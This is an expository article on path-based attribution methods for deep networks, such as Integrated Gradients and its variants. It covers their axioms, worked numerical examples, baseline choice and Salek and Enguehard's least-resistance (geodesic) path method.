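# Path-based explanations of deep networks, and whether least-resistance paths show the features a model uses

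## What a path-based explanation computes

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, that are fitted to examples during training. Nobody writes down the rule the trained network follows, so it is hard to work out from the weights why a particular input led to a particular output. Path-based explanations are a family of methods that address this by giving each part of the input a number, its share of the output. They start from a reference input that carries no information, such as a black image, and gradually change it into the input of interest, adding up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way.

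The scores depend on the route between the reference and the input. Most users choose a straight line. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) proposed a route that avoids places where the model's output changes steeply, and argued that it gives more faithful scores. Whether these scores identify the features a model uses depends first on what any path-based score measures.

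### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Someone who questions a model's decision usually wants to know which parts of the input produced the output. In a linear model, the coefficients show this directly. If the output is b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, changing xᵢ changes the output by bᵢ times that change, whatever the values of the other variables. A deep network has no such coefficients. The nearest equivalent is its gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures the rate at which the output f changes for very small changes in xᵢ.

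The trouble is that the gradient at the input can be zero for a variable that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Researchers call this flattening saturation. Suppose the reference is 0 and the input is 2. The derivative at 2 is 0, so a method that measures importance by the derivative assigns none to x, even though x is the only variable and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

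Large networks also saturate. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested a 22-layer image classifier on thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They multiplied each photograph's pixel intensities by a factor running from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). The winning label's score levelled off for all thirty photographs, for most of them at about a fifth of the original brightness. The classifier's last step, the softmax, squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1 and would cause some flattening by itself, but the scores before that step and the activity of the intermediate layers levelled off too.

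The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with the largest gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradients had highlighted parts of the picture that were not needed for the label. This is a single image, but they report that gradients often failed to mark the relevant pixels in others.

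### The formula

A path attribution needs a model, a baseline and a path. The model is a function f that takes n numbers and returns one. For a classifier with a thousand labels, f is the score of a single label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three intensities per pixel, so n is 150,528. The baseline x′ is the reference input. Users normally pick one for which the model's score is close to zero, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word. The path γ is a curve that starts at the baseline, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the input, γ(1) = x, with γ(t) the intermediate input at time t. The i-th component of its velocity, γᵢ′(t), is the rate at which coordinate i changes at time t.

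The attribution of feature i is then

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

The first factor is the change in output per unit change in xᵢ at the current point on the path. The second is how fast xᵢ is changing. Their product is the rate at which the change in xᵢ is changing the output at that point, and the integral adds up these contributions over the whole path. A coordinate therefore gets attribution only from the parts of the path where it is changing and the output responds to it.

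On a straight line, γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), the velocity is constant and comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

This special case is Integrated Gradients, which the 2017 paper introduced and which is still the best known of the family. It gives the expected answer for the saturating function. The path is γ(t) = 2t, so its velocity is 2. The derivative of f is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its integral over t is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

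In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, each requiring one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and used up to 1,000 for a translation system. For the saturating function, the sum is 0.8 with ten points and 0.98 with a hundred, if the derivative at the kink is set to 0, as is common in software. The user can detect the shortfall because a property called completeness gives the correct total in advance.

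### Completeness and the other axioms

Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. It follows from two standard facts of calculus. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right-hand side becomes A₁ + … + Aₙ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)), which is f(x) − f(x′). This argument doesn't depend on the path's shape, so completeness holds for both straight and curved paths.

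Attributions computed from partial derivatives at a single point may not sum to the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) illustrates this with a firm that buys goods abroad. The firm's spending is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. Integrating the partial derivatives along the straight line from the initial to the final values instead gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

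The proof of completeness needs care for networks with ReLU units, because their output has creases where the derivative does not exist. The 2017 paper assumed that f only needs to be continuous and have a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough, because Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. They proved completeness under the stronger condition that there is a limit on how steep f can get and that f has a derivative at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the steepness condition, but the condition on the path can fail. For example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along the crease of max(x, y), so the formula gives no answer there.

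The literature on attribution judges methods by several further axioms, meaning properties that a reasonable method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however different their internal wiring.
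- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

Integrated Gradients has all of these properties, but other path attributions may not. Linearity requires the same path for the two models and for their sum. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) makes clear that sensitivity requires a monotone path, one along which each coordinate only rises or only falls. A path that is not monotone can violate sensitivity. For example, let f = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0, and input (1, 0), where it is 1. Suppose the path raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then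 lowers x₂ back to 0. The output stays at 0 until the last step, so x₂ gets a score of 1 and x₁ gets 0, although only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input.

Completeness does not prevent this, because it constrains only the sum of the scores. It also allows a large positive score to offset a large negative one. Salek and Enguehard therefore propose another axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to sum to the absolute value of the change in output.

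### How the path changes the credit

A product of two variables shows how much the path matters. Let f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and with respect to x₂ it is x₁.

On the straight line γ(t) = (t, t), both velocities are 1, so each variable receives a credit of ∫₀¹ t dt = ½.

Now take the smooth curve γ(t) = (t, tⁿ), which has the same endpoints. The two integrals are

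A₁ = ∫₀¹ tⁿ dt = 1/(n + 1)

A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · n tⁿ⁻¹ dt = n/(n + 1)

For n = 9 the credit is (0.1, 0.9). The function and the endpoints are the same as before, both sets of scores sum to 1, and neither has any numerical error. On this curve, x₁ does most of its increasing while x₂ is still near zero, so it has little effect on the product. By the time x₂ increases, x₁ is already large, so x₂ gets most of the credit. Lerma and Lucas interpret the scores for this function geometrically. If the path is drawn in the unit square, the score of x₁ is the area under it and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Choosing the path can therefore produce any split between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

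The symmetry axiom rules out the curve that gives (0.1, 0.9), because the two variables play identical roles. But the axiom applies only to interchangeable features with equal values, and two pixels of a photograph rarely meet both conditions. For most inputs, the choice of path has to be justified some other way. The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, note that with (1, 0) as the baseline for the same product, the straight line gives all the credit to x₂.

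### From cost sharing to neural networks

The formula goes back to a 1974 book by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and economists adopted it to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. The method starts from zero demand, raises all demands in proportion until they reach their actual levels, and charges each participant the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. This is the straight-line integral with the cost function in place of the network. Economists later proved that this rule, called Aumann–Shapley pricing, is the only one that satisfies certain sets of fairness axioms. One set requires, among other things, that participants pay in proportion to their demands when cost depends only on total demand.

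Sun and Sundararajan adapted the idea from sharing a cost to explaining a change. Unlike the economists' version, theirs allows a starting point other than zero and a function that can fall as well as rise, so a negative share makes sense. Sundararajan and two colleagues at Google then applied it to deep networks in 2016 and put it in axiomatic form in 2017. They turned to axioms because, they wrote, every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

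The axioms prove less than the 2017 paper claimed. It stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false if "path methods" means methods that use monotone paths or averages over them. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem which assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that shares are never negative, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. The claim does hold with an extra axiom, which says that no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. Lerma and Lucas refuted the symmetry claim with a method that uses a straight path whenever the symmetry axiom applies and a curved path otherwise.

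Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored the straight line's special status with a sounder argument. They proved that, among monotone path methods, it is the only one that both preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when a variable changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They still think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. A user who finds the extra axioms compelling has a reason to use the straight line, but that reason concerns dividing credit fairly and would be the same for every model.

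### Scores, reliance and the two meanings of "feature"

People who read an attribution usually want to learn what the model depends on. A model relies causally on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. This describes the model, not the world, so a bird classifier may rely on water in the background even though water does not make a bird a duck. The reflex camera experiment was a small test of causal reliance. The researchers changed one region, left the rest alone, and saw almost no effect on the score.

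An attribution differs from the effect of an intervention, and Sarpong and Commey count confusion between the two as a major source of misinterpretation. A nonzero score for a feature implies that the output responds to that feature somewhere along the path, but the size of the score need not match the effect of any particular change. In the product example, setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 at the input (1, 1) takes the output from 1 to 0. These two effects sum to 2, while completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, so the scores have to divide between the variables a change in output that each intervention produces in full.

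A feature's score can even be zero when the model relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit and x₂ none. The Shapley–Shubik method averages over the two orders in which the variables can be switched from baseline to input, and gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. But x₂ does matter by the causal definition, because setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, although lowering it from 3 to 2 changes nothing. A claim about causal reliance therefore has to specify both the feature and the change made to it.

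The word "feature" also has two meanings. Path attribution methods score features in the narrow sense of input coordinates, such as the red intensity of one pixel. Users mostly ask about features in the ordinary sense of patterns, such as water in the background, a striped texture, or a polite tone.

Path-based scores can be easy to interpret for text, because the scores of the numbers that represent a word add up to a score for the word, and a word is something a person can name. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" pushed it towards yes/no. Images are harder because water in a photograph, for example, covers thousands of pixels, and no single pixel can be identified as water. The scores can be added up over the region of water, but the same pixels also carry brightness,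 colour and the line of the horizon, and the total does not show which of these the model responds to.

When the same researchers examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the edges of lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. That may well be right, but they inferred it from a map of pixel scores. A direct test would alter the boundaries and see whether the grade changes. More broadly, the 2017 paper acknowledges that Integrated Gradients does not address how input features interact or what logic the network applies to them.

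## How the path and its starting point are chosen

Choosing a path means choosing the intermediate inputs at which the method computes gradients. For a photograph and a black baseline, these inputs could be darkened copies of the photograph, blurred copies, other realistic pictures, or copies in which some pixels are at their final brightness and the rest are still black. A network's gradients can differ greatly between these kinds of input.

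### The straight line and its noise

Integrated Gradients scales every feature by the same fraction. This rule requires no knowledge of the data or the model, but it assumes that gradients at dimmed images are informative about the image at full brightness. It is also fast, because all the points are fixed in advance and a computer can process them in batches. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) measured an average of 1.6 milliseconds per step for ResNet101, a standard image classifier.

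On images, the straight-line path tends to scatter scores over pixels that have no visible connection with the label. In a photograph labelled "house finch" from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), many pixels outside the bird received scores. The paper traces part of this noise to a mismatch between the rate at which the output changes along the path and the size of the whole gradient, which also counts directions that the path does not take. The gradient was about ten times larger in the paper's measurements. For one photograph, the output barely changed after the first 30 per cent of the path, but the gradient stayed large.

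At such a point, the pixels' contributions are large but have opposite signs, so they almost cancel in the total. A single pixel's contributions would also cancel over the whole path if the gradient kept changing direction at random. But Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so the contributions build up. They attribute the large gradients to the shape of the model's output, because some images very close to the path have much higher or lower scores than those on it.

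The model f = x₁ + x₁x₂ is useful for comparing the remedies. Its output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2 at the input (1, 1). Its partial derivatives are 1 + x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂. The straight line from the baseline to the input gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5. The model relies causally on both variables, because setting x₁ to 0 at the input lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 1.

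### Paths set by the image

Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Each intermediate pixel is an average of the original pixels around it, weighted by a bell curve that narrows until only the pixel itself counts. This order reflects the assumption that coarse shapes should appear before fine detail. Because the path starts from the blurred copy, the user does not have to pick a baseline colour. According to Myana and colleagues, blurring makes each step take about six times as long as a step on the straight line. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the method also tends to favour high-contrast edges, so its maps often trace an object's outline.

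Kim and colleagues keep the order from coarse to fine but obtain it from a singular value decomposition. For each colour channel, this writes the table of differences between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns:

x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and σᵢ is its size. The patterns run from largest to smallest. Spectral Integrated Gradients adds them along the path

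γ(t) = x′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(t) σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where φᵢ(t) is the share of pattern i that is present at time t. It rises steadily from 0 at time sᵢ to 1 at time sᵢ + ω, with

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4. The largest pattern then enters between t = 0 and t = 0.4, a pattern half that size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest between about 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all patterns enter together and the path is the straight line. The method requires one decomposition per image and took about 16 per cent longer than Integrated Gradients in their tests.

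The first k patterns give the best least-squares approximation to the full difference possible with k patterns. Kim and colleagues say that this justifies how they build the path but does not show that the scores are faithful to the model. The decomposition does not use the model, and the size of each pattern reflects how much of the image's variation it carries, which need not match what a classifier uses. The order of the patterns also affects the credit each one gets. When an output requires both shape and texture, most of the rise comes when texture is added after shape, just as the variable that increases last gets most of the credit in a product. In a pilot study on text, where large patterns have no obvious link to meaning, the method approached the performance of Integrated Gradients only when ω was large, which makes the path nearly straight.

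### Paths that stay near realistic data

A photograph at a tenth of its brightness is unlike most training images, and a point halfway between two word vectors usually represents no word. Such inputs are off the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie, and training does little to control how a network responds to them. Several methods therefore use a generative model to keep the path near the manifold. A common choice is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns a code back into an image.

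Enhanced Integrated Gradients, in the version that Kim and colleagues tested, encodes the baseline and the input, moves in a straight line from one code to the other, and decodes the codes in between. Equal steps between codes can produce very unequal changes in the image, however. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, correct for this by measuring each step by the change it makes in the decoded image. Let J be the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives at code z. A small step dz changes the image by J dz, so the squared length of the step is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. The matrix JᵀJ is the metric, and a path z(t) has length

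L = ∫₀¹ √(z′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ z′(t)) dt

The method follows the geodesic, the path for which this length is smallest.

To find the shortest path, the computer represents it as a chain of codes with fixed ends. It then adjusts the codes in between to reduce the sum of squared differences between neighbouring decoded images. This sum approximates the path's energy, and the path with the lowest energy is the shortest path, travelled at constant speed. The classifier's gradients at the decoded images then give the attribution in the usual way.

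The metric depends on the decoder, not the classifier, so two classifiers that rely on different parts of the same photograph get the same path. Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic Integrated Gradients takes its metric from the explained model instead. The decoder also introduces error. The path ends at the decoder's reconstruction rather than the photograph itself, so the scores sum to the change in output between two reconstructions. Zaher and colleagues reduced this mismatch by training their classifiers on reconstructed images, but someone explaining an existing classifier cannot do that.

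A study of human judgements lends some support to the idea behind these methods. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) splits attributions for handwritten digits into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Participants, who did not know the study's purpose, judged the part along the manifold to be more structured. This is evidence about how the maps look to people, but a network may well rely on patterns that people find unstructured, and the comparison could not detect that.

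Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also supply realistic intermediate images. Kim and colleagues describe Denoising Diffusion Path as one such method. Its main drawback is that it needs a suitable diffusion model. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces each intermediate input with a probability distribution over inputs. The distribution contains little information about the features at first and gradually reveals more. The scores add up the changes in the model's expected output along the path.

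### Paths set by the explained model

Kapishnikov and colleagues let the model itself determine the path. Ideally, they would use the path that minimises

ℓ = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)| dt

This is the total of all contributions, counted without their signs. By completeness, ℓ cannot be smaller than the absolute value of f(x) − f(x′), and any excess comes from contributions that cancel each other. An exact solution would require knowing how the model behaves at every point of the input space. Guided Integrated Gradients therefore approximates it with a greedy rule, one that picks the move that looks best at each step:

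1. Compute the partial derivative of the output with respect to every feature, starting at the baseline.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their values in the input, select the tenth with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those features towards their input values, and add to each one's score its derivative times the distance it moved.
4. Repeat from the new point until all features have reached their input values.

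For f = x₁ + x₁x₂, the derivatives at the baseline are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first. Its derivative equals x₁, which stays at 0 while x₂ rises to 1, so x₂ gets a score of 0. Then x₁ moves with a derivative of 2 and gets a score of 2, the whole change in the output. Yet setting x₂ to 0 at the input would halve the output. The objective ℓ also equals 2 on the straight line, because no contributions cancel there, so the zero for x₂ comes entirely from the greedy rule and not from the objective.

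The path can be longer than the straight line by a factor of up to √n for n features, or 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Long detours can lead to unrealistic inputs. Zaher and colleagues warn that the path may stray into regions associated with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Kapishnikov and colleagues anticipated that the path could stray, so they divide the straight line into segments and run the greedy rule on each one. This forces the path back to the line at every division point, called an anchor. They suggest 20 anchors by default. Adding more brings the result closer to that of Integrated Gradients, including the noise that the method is meant to avoid. Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients (2026) addresses the same problem by combining the greedy choice of features with a path that stays close to the data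 manifold.

Each step depends on the gradient at the previous step, so the computer cannot process the points for one image in parallel. Myana and colleagues measured 31.7 milliseconds per step, twenty times as long as Integrated Gradients takes. A method whose path depends on the model also may not satisfy the linearity axiom.

### Keeping the path and changing the weights

Another way to reduce noise is to keep the path and change how each step's credit is divided among the features. Myana and colleagues describe a family of such methods. If the output changes by δf from one point to the next, feature i receives wᵢ · δf, where the shares w₁, …, wₙ depend on the gradient and sum to 1. A feature's attribution is the sum of its credit over all steps. Completeness holds because the credit assigned at each step adds up to the change in output at that step.

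Integrated Gradients fits this scheme approximately. On the straight line, a feature's share is proportional to its derivative times its total change between baseline and input. Such shares can be negative, and they can also be very large when the contributions nearly cancel, which is how noise enters. Important Direction Gradient Integration, or IDGI, makes the shares proportional to the squared derivatives:

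wᵢ = gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

Here gᵢ is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the current point. All shares now lie between 0 and 1, so contributions within a step cannot cancel. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂ along the straight-line path, IDGI gives about 1.77 to x₁ and 0.23 to x₂.

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, the method that Myana and colleagues propose, starts from the idea that credit should be spread as evenly as possible unless the gradients give a reason to concentrate it. They maximise the entropy of the shares, a measure of evenness, while requiring the average squared derivative under those shares to reach a chosen level. The solution is a softmax:

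wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(gₙ²/τ))

The temperature τ controls how concentrated the shares are. A small τ gives almost everything to the feature with the largest derivative, while a very large τ gives every feature nearly the same share. Myana and colleagues found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks. At that setting, derivatives of 3, 2 and 0 give shares of 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04, compared with 0.69, 0.31 and 0 under IDGI. The method takes about 25 per cent more computation per step than Integrated Gradients.

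The softmax is meant to keep a tiny change to the image from producing a very different map. Myana and colleagues split the change in the scores into a part due to the model's output and a part due to the shares. They proved an upper bound on the second part that shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, provided that the gradient changes at a limited rate. For ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at creases, the proof applies to a slightly smoothed version of the network.

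A softmax share is never zero, so a feature that has no effect on the function still gets credit, which violates the dummy axiom. If all squared derivatives are far below τ, the shares are almost equal, and the map is stable partly because it hardly distinguishes between features. Myana and colleagues acknowledge this effect of a large τ and note that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

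IDGI and the softmax method also lose information about whether a feature raises or lowers the output. When the output rises during a step, every feature gets a share of zero or more, even if it pushes the output down. If the output rises along the whole path, all scores are non-negative and sum to the total change, so their absolute values have the same sum. Both methods then satisfy no-cancellation completeness regardless of which features the model relies on.

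Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, weight whole stretches of the path instead of individual features. Their method draws several baselines at random from the straight line between the original baseline and the input, applies Integrated Gradients from each, and averages the results. A gradient at time t enters the calculation only when the sampled baseline lies before t. The average is therefore a single weighted integral:

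Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(t) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where G(t) is the probability that the sampled baseline lies at or before t. If all positions are equally likely, G(t) = t, so gradients near the input count most. This costs no more than Integrated Gradients, because the weighted integral makes the random sampling unnecessary. The scores no longer sum to f(x) − f(x′). They sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the sampled baselines.

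Kamalov and colleagues treat the noise in the gradients as random and independent from point to point, and prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the scores to a third. But the weighting also shrinks the signal. If a feature's true derivative is constant along the path, its score falls to 50 per cent while the typical size of the noise falls only to 58 per cent, so the noise grows relative to the signal. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that gradients along the path are correlated, which conflicts with the independence assumption. The score can fall further when the output saturates. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, it drops from 1 to 0.25, because the method gives the least weight to the early part of the path, where the output rises.

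### Avoiding steep regions or emphasising them

Guided Integrated Gradients and Geodesic Integrated Gradients are designed to keep the path away from steep regions. Kim and colleagues describe two methods that move toward them instead. IG² follows steeper gradients to avoid saturation, and Adversarial Gradient Integration follows paths of steepest ascent from adversarial examples. IDGI and the softmax method use a given path but assign the most credit to the features with the largest derivatives. Myana and colleagues object that Guided Integrated Gradients discards useful signal along with the noise by avoiding large gradients.

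The disagreement arises partly because the two groups focus on different kinds of steepness. Kapishnikov and colleagues worry about places where the gradient is large but the output hardly changes along the path. Myana and colleagues want to emphasise places where the output does change. Averaging over 100 photographs, they found that the output along the straight line is flat at first, then rises quickly, then levels off, and they regard the rise as holding the evidence for the label. The two views are compatible. No path can avoid the rise, because the total change in output, f(x) − f(x′), is fixed, so the choice of path only changes which features are moving when the output rises.

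Guided Integrated Gradients avoids large derivatives and IDGI rewards them, yet both can shift scores in the same direction. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂, the straight line gives x₂ a score of 0.5, while IDGI gives it 0.23 and Guided Integrated Gradients gives it 0. Guided Integrated Gradients moves x₂ while the derivative with respect to x₂ is small, and IDGI gives x₂ a small share because that derivative is small. A cleaner map can therefore give less credit to a feature whose effect depends on another feature.

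The approaches disagree more sharply about whether large contributions that cancel are noise. Let f = 100x₁ − 100x₂ + x₃. When all three variables move from 0 to 1, the output rises by only 1. The derivatives are constant, so every path gives scores of 100, −100 and 1. These are correct by the causal definition, since setting x₁ to 0 at the input lowers the output by 100. IDGI reports about 0.5 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and almost nothing for x₃, which hides the size of the first two effects and the fact that x₂ lowers the output. In a deep network, similar pairs of large scores may come from irregular gradients at unrealistic images or from strong evidence for and against a label. The scores alone do not show which, so suppressing such pairs relies on an assumption about the model.

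### The baseline problem

A better path may not solve a problem caused by the starting point. In Integrated Gradients, the score of feature i contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. The zero correctly reflects that replacing black with black changes nothing, but the scores don't show whether replacing the black pixels with white ones would change the label. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels.

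Guided Integrated Gradients also gives no attribution to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input, because it never changes that feature. Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients has the same limitation, although it is presented as a way to address baseline dependence. Its baselines all lie between the black image and the input, so a pixel that is black in the input is black in every baseline.

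Some other methods can give such a pixel a nonzero score. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image, in which neighbouring pixels have brightened it. Spectral Integrated Gradients can raise the pixel and lower it again. For example, in a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black one, the largest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of about 0.45, which the smaller pattern then removes. IDGI and the softmax method divide credit regardless of how far a feature has moved, so they can credit a pixel that never changes. These nonzero scores are not necessarily better, because they depend on the path taken or the weighting rule and do not measure the effect of any specific change to the pixel.

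A more direct solution is to average over several baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues tried averaging a black and a white baseline, and averaging two random ones. With black and white, a black pixel gets half the score it would get against white alone. Expected Gradients averages over baselines drawn from the training set, so a pixel is certain to score zero only if it matches all of them. The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baselines. They show how the image differs from typical training images, which is often closer to what users want to know. Averaging takes more computation, since a full calculation needs a separate path for every baseline.

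A baseline can also be computed for each image. Myana and colleagues mention methods that optimise the baseline through repeated counterfactual updates, which are changes that steer the image towards a different output. The user then doesn't have to choose an arbitrary colour, but the baseline depends on the model and the search procedure, which makes scores for different images harder to compare.

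A baseline that is harmless in tests of one method may not be harmless elsewhere. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their own method. Plain colours gave results close to those for black, but random noise reduced the overlap between the map and the object by three quarters on one network and barely changed it on another.

The table below lists the methods with their assumptions and running times. The times per step are relative to Integrated Gradients and come from Myana and colleagues. For Spectral Integrated Gradients, the table instead gives the total time per image that Kim and colleagues report.

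| Method | Path | Geometric assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Straight line | Gradients at evenly scaled inputs are informative | One gradient per step, in parallel |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | From blurred to sharp | Coarse structure should come before detail | About 6 times as long per step |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Largest singular patterns first | Large patterns carry the structure that matters | About 1.16 times as long per image |
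| Enhanced Integrated Gradients | Straight line between codes | Straight lines in code space give realistic images | A trained autoencoder |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | Geodesic under the decoder's metric | The decoder captures the shape of the data manifold | A trained autoencoder and a path search |
| Denoising Diffusion Path | Images from a diffusion model | The diffusion model keeps images realistic | A suitable diffusion model |
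| Guided Integrated Gradients | Features with the smallest derivatives first | Large gradients off the path are noise | About 20 times as long per step |
| IDGI | Any path, with squared-derivative shares | Large derivatives mark the important features | About 1.2 times as long per step |
| Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients | Any path, with softmax shares | Credit should be even unless gradients are large | About 1.25 times as long per step |
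| Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients | Straight line, with more weight near the input | Gradients near the baseline are less reliable | Same as Integrated Gradients |
| Expected Gradients | Straight lines from many training examples | Training examples represent a typical input | One path per baseline |

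## How the least-resistance method works

Salek and Enguehard first posted Geodesic Integrated Gradients in February 2025 and have since revised the paper. The method uses the gradients of the model it explains to choose a path, and is meant to penalize paths through regions where the model's output changes steeply.

### The half-moons and the black jets

The half-moons are a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Salek and Enguehard generated 10,000 such points with random noise and trained a small ReLU network to tell the upper crescent from the lower. They trained it long enough that its output became almost flat everywhere except in a narrow, steep band along the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches. Their baseline was the point (−0.5, −0.5), where they expected the network's score to be close to zero.

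Points well inside the upper crescent all get nearly the same output, so the researchers expected them to get nearly the same attributions. But Integrated Gradients gave very different attributions to those whose straight line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep band. One coordinate of such a point could get a large positive score and the other an equally large negative score.

For example, suppose the gradient inside the band is (−10, 10) and the output rises by 1 from one side of the band to the other. A stretch of path that moves by (0.5, 0.5) runs along the band. It adds −5 to the horizontal score and 5 to the vertical score, although the output does not change. A path that crosses the band at right angles moves by only (−0.05, 0.05). It adds 0.5 to each score, and the output rises by 1. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the large scores that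 cancel in the first.

It is questionable whether equal outputs should produce equal scores. The model may be equally confident about two points but rely on different coordinates at each. A sideways shift is more likely than a vertical one to change the class where the nearest part of the boundary is vertical, and less likely where it is horizontal. The size of the scores is better evidence of a fault. In the example, no change to either coordinate could alter the output by 5, because the two sides of the band differ by only 1.

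The other motivating case is a photograph of black jets, with ConvNeXt as the image classifier and a black image as the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero against a black baseline, so its map left the jets blank and showed artefacts outside their outlines, although the jets were the objects being classified. The map from Geodesic Integrated Gradients highlighted the jets. Salek and Enguehard show five more photographs and conclude that their method is not sensitive to the choice of a black baseline.

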